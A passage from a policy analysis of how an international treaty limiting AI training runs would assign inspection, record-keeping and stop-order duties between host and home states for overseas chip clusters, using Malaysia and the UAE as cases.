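| B, Malaysia outside | Host | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Malaysia, but it has no duty to | No state |
| B, Malaysia outside | Home | US | Malaysia, if it consents | US | US | US |
| B, Malaysia outside | Chip | Recipient, to the US | Recipient, if Malaysia consents | Recipient | Nobody quickly | No state, if the US stops supply |
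| B, Malaysia outside | Both | US | Malaysia, if it consents | US | US | US, unless it did all it could |

The column on stopping a run covers only the powers that each clause relies on. Under all four clauses, the United States would keep its existing powers over American operators.

None of the clauses binds the tenant's home state in Case B, although the tenant's engineers may start the run from there. The agreement needs another sentence to cover them: "Each party shall forbid its companies, its nationals and everyone on its territory to start a forbidden run anywhere." Their government could then question and punish them, which neither Malaysia nor the United States could easily do.

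### Case B with Malaysia outside the agreement

Malaysia could plausibly stay out of a treaty that limits AI training. VOA does not list it among the signatories of the San Francisco Declaration, which the UAE joined. But the declaration does not limit training, so it is only weak evidence of how either country would respond to such a treaty.

The MIRI draft would normally stop members from sending new AI chips to Johor, but it is unclear what would happen to the chips already there. The United States would have to declare those chips if "jurisdiction" covers American companies abroad, but no member would have to if it covers only territory. A company from a non-member state could still rent chips inside member states, because Scher and colleagues allow remote access and rely on inspectors to monitor those machines. They say members could ban such rentals if necessary.

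The draft offers a precedent for inspecting a site in a place that has not joined. Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it lets the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement that also includes the United States. Malaysia could sign a similar agreement with the United States and the AI inspectorate without accepting limits on its own companies. Members could make this more likely by barring their companies from building, running or supplying a covered cluster in any non-member state that has not accepted inspections in writing.

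For a cluster already running, the rule would have to allow some time, because the logs depend on the American operator staying. It would be better for the United States to make the operator refuse any job above the limit and send its records to the inspectorate while the governments negotiated. Malaysia would not have to let inspectors in for this to work, though it could forbid the local subsidiary to cooperate.

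A host that joined and later left would, in theory, be easier to deal with. *Article XV* of the draft on the book's website requires a withdrawing state to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, either transfer its covered clusters to approved control outside its territory or make them permanently inoperable. In Johor, the machines might belong to an American company, which would want compensation if Malaysia destroyed them. The host should therefore have to warn foreign investors about the rule before they build.

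### Conflicting orders

If both states had full duties, they could also give the same company conflicting orders. Washington might tell the operator in Abu Dhabi to stop a job while the UAE tells it to continue because the tenant is an Emirati ministry. The stop order should prevail for a short fixed period, perhaps 72 hours, while the inspectorate examines the logs. An unnecessary pause costs some rent, which the government that ordered it could repay, but nobody can reliably undo a finished run once the tenant has copied the weights. For the same reason, an order to preserve records should override any law or contract that requires the company to delete them.

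If the host's law forbids the company to give records to a foreign government, the company should send them to the inspectorate, and both states should exempt those transfers from their secrecy laws. Neither country should punish a company that follows these rules. Otherwise the company would be in the same position as the Bank of Nova Scotia, which an American court punished for obeying Caribbean secrecy laws. If the two governments still disagree after the 72 hours, an arbitrator they chose in advance could decide within days.

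### Repeated inspections and the fear of foreign control

One inspection should satisfy both states' duties, since operators would reasonably complain if the host, the home state and the inspectorate each inspected the same chips. The host would admit and escort the inspectors, the home state could send an observer, and both would receive the report. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's Host State rules, by contrast, the host has no clear right to see the findings. Any annual limit on inspections should apply to each site or operator, so that inspections of American-run sites in Malaysia do not use up Malaysia's quota.

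Some hosts would see the home state's duty as an excuse for foreign control. The UAE already accepts American security conditions in return for chips, but France wrote its sovereign cloud rules to escape this kind of influence. The agreement could limit the home state to giving orders to the parent company at home, require it to notify the host of each order as it is issued, and forbid it to use the information for anything else. The inspectorate would then decide whether an order stayed in force. A government that still objected to any American role could choose a local operator, as in Case C, and take on the whole duty itself.

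Home states would also have reasons to hesitate. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight duties may affect American providers' ability to sell abroad, including to foreign governments. The MIRI draft would go further by requiring inspectors representing both the United States and China to be physically present at a training site and to approve any monitored run before it started. Washington would be reluctant to let Chinese officials approve work at an American company's site in Abu Dhabi. Inspectors might be easier to accept if they could routinely see only chip counts, customers' names, and the size and length of each job, and if they needed evidence of a breach before examining model weights.

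In return, the United States would get the same access to sites that Chinese companies run abroad. There are far fewer of those, so this exchange alone would be a poor deal for the United States. China would have to make up the difference through its duties as a host, because most Chinese computing is in China, where American officials currently have no right to inspect it.
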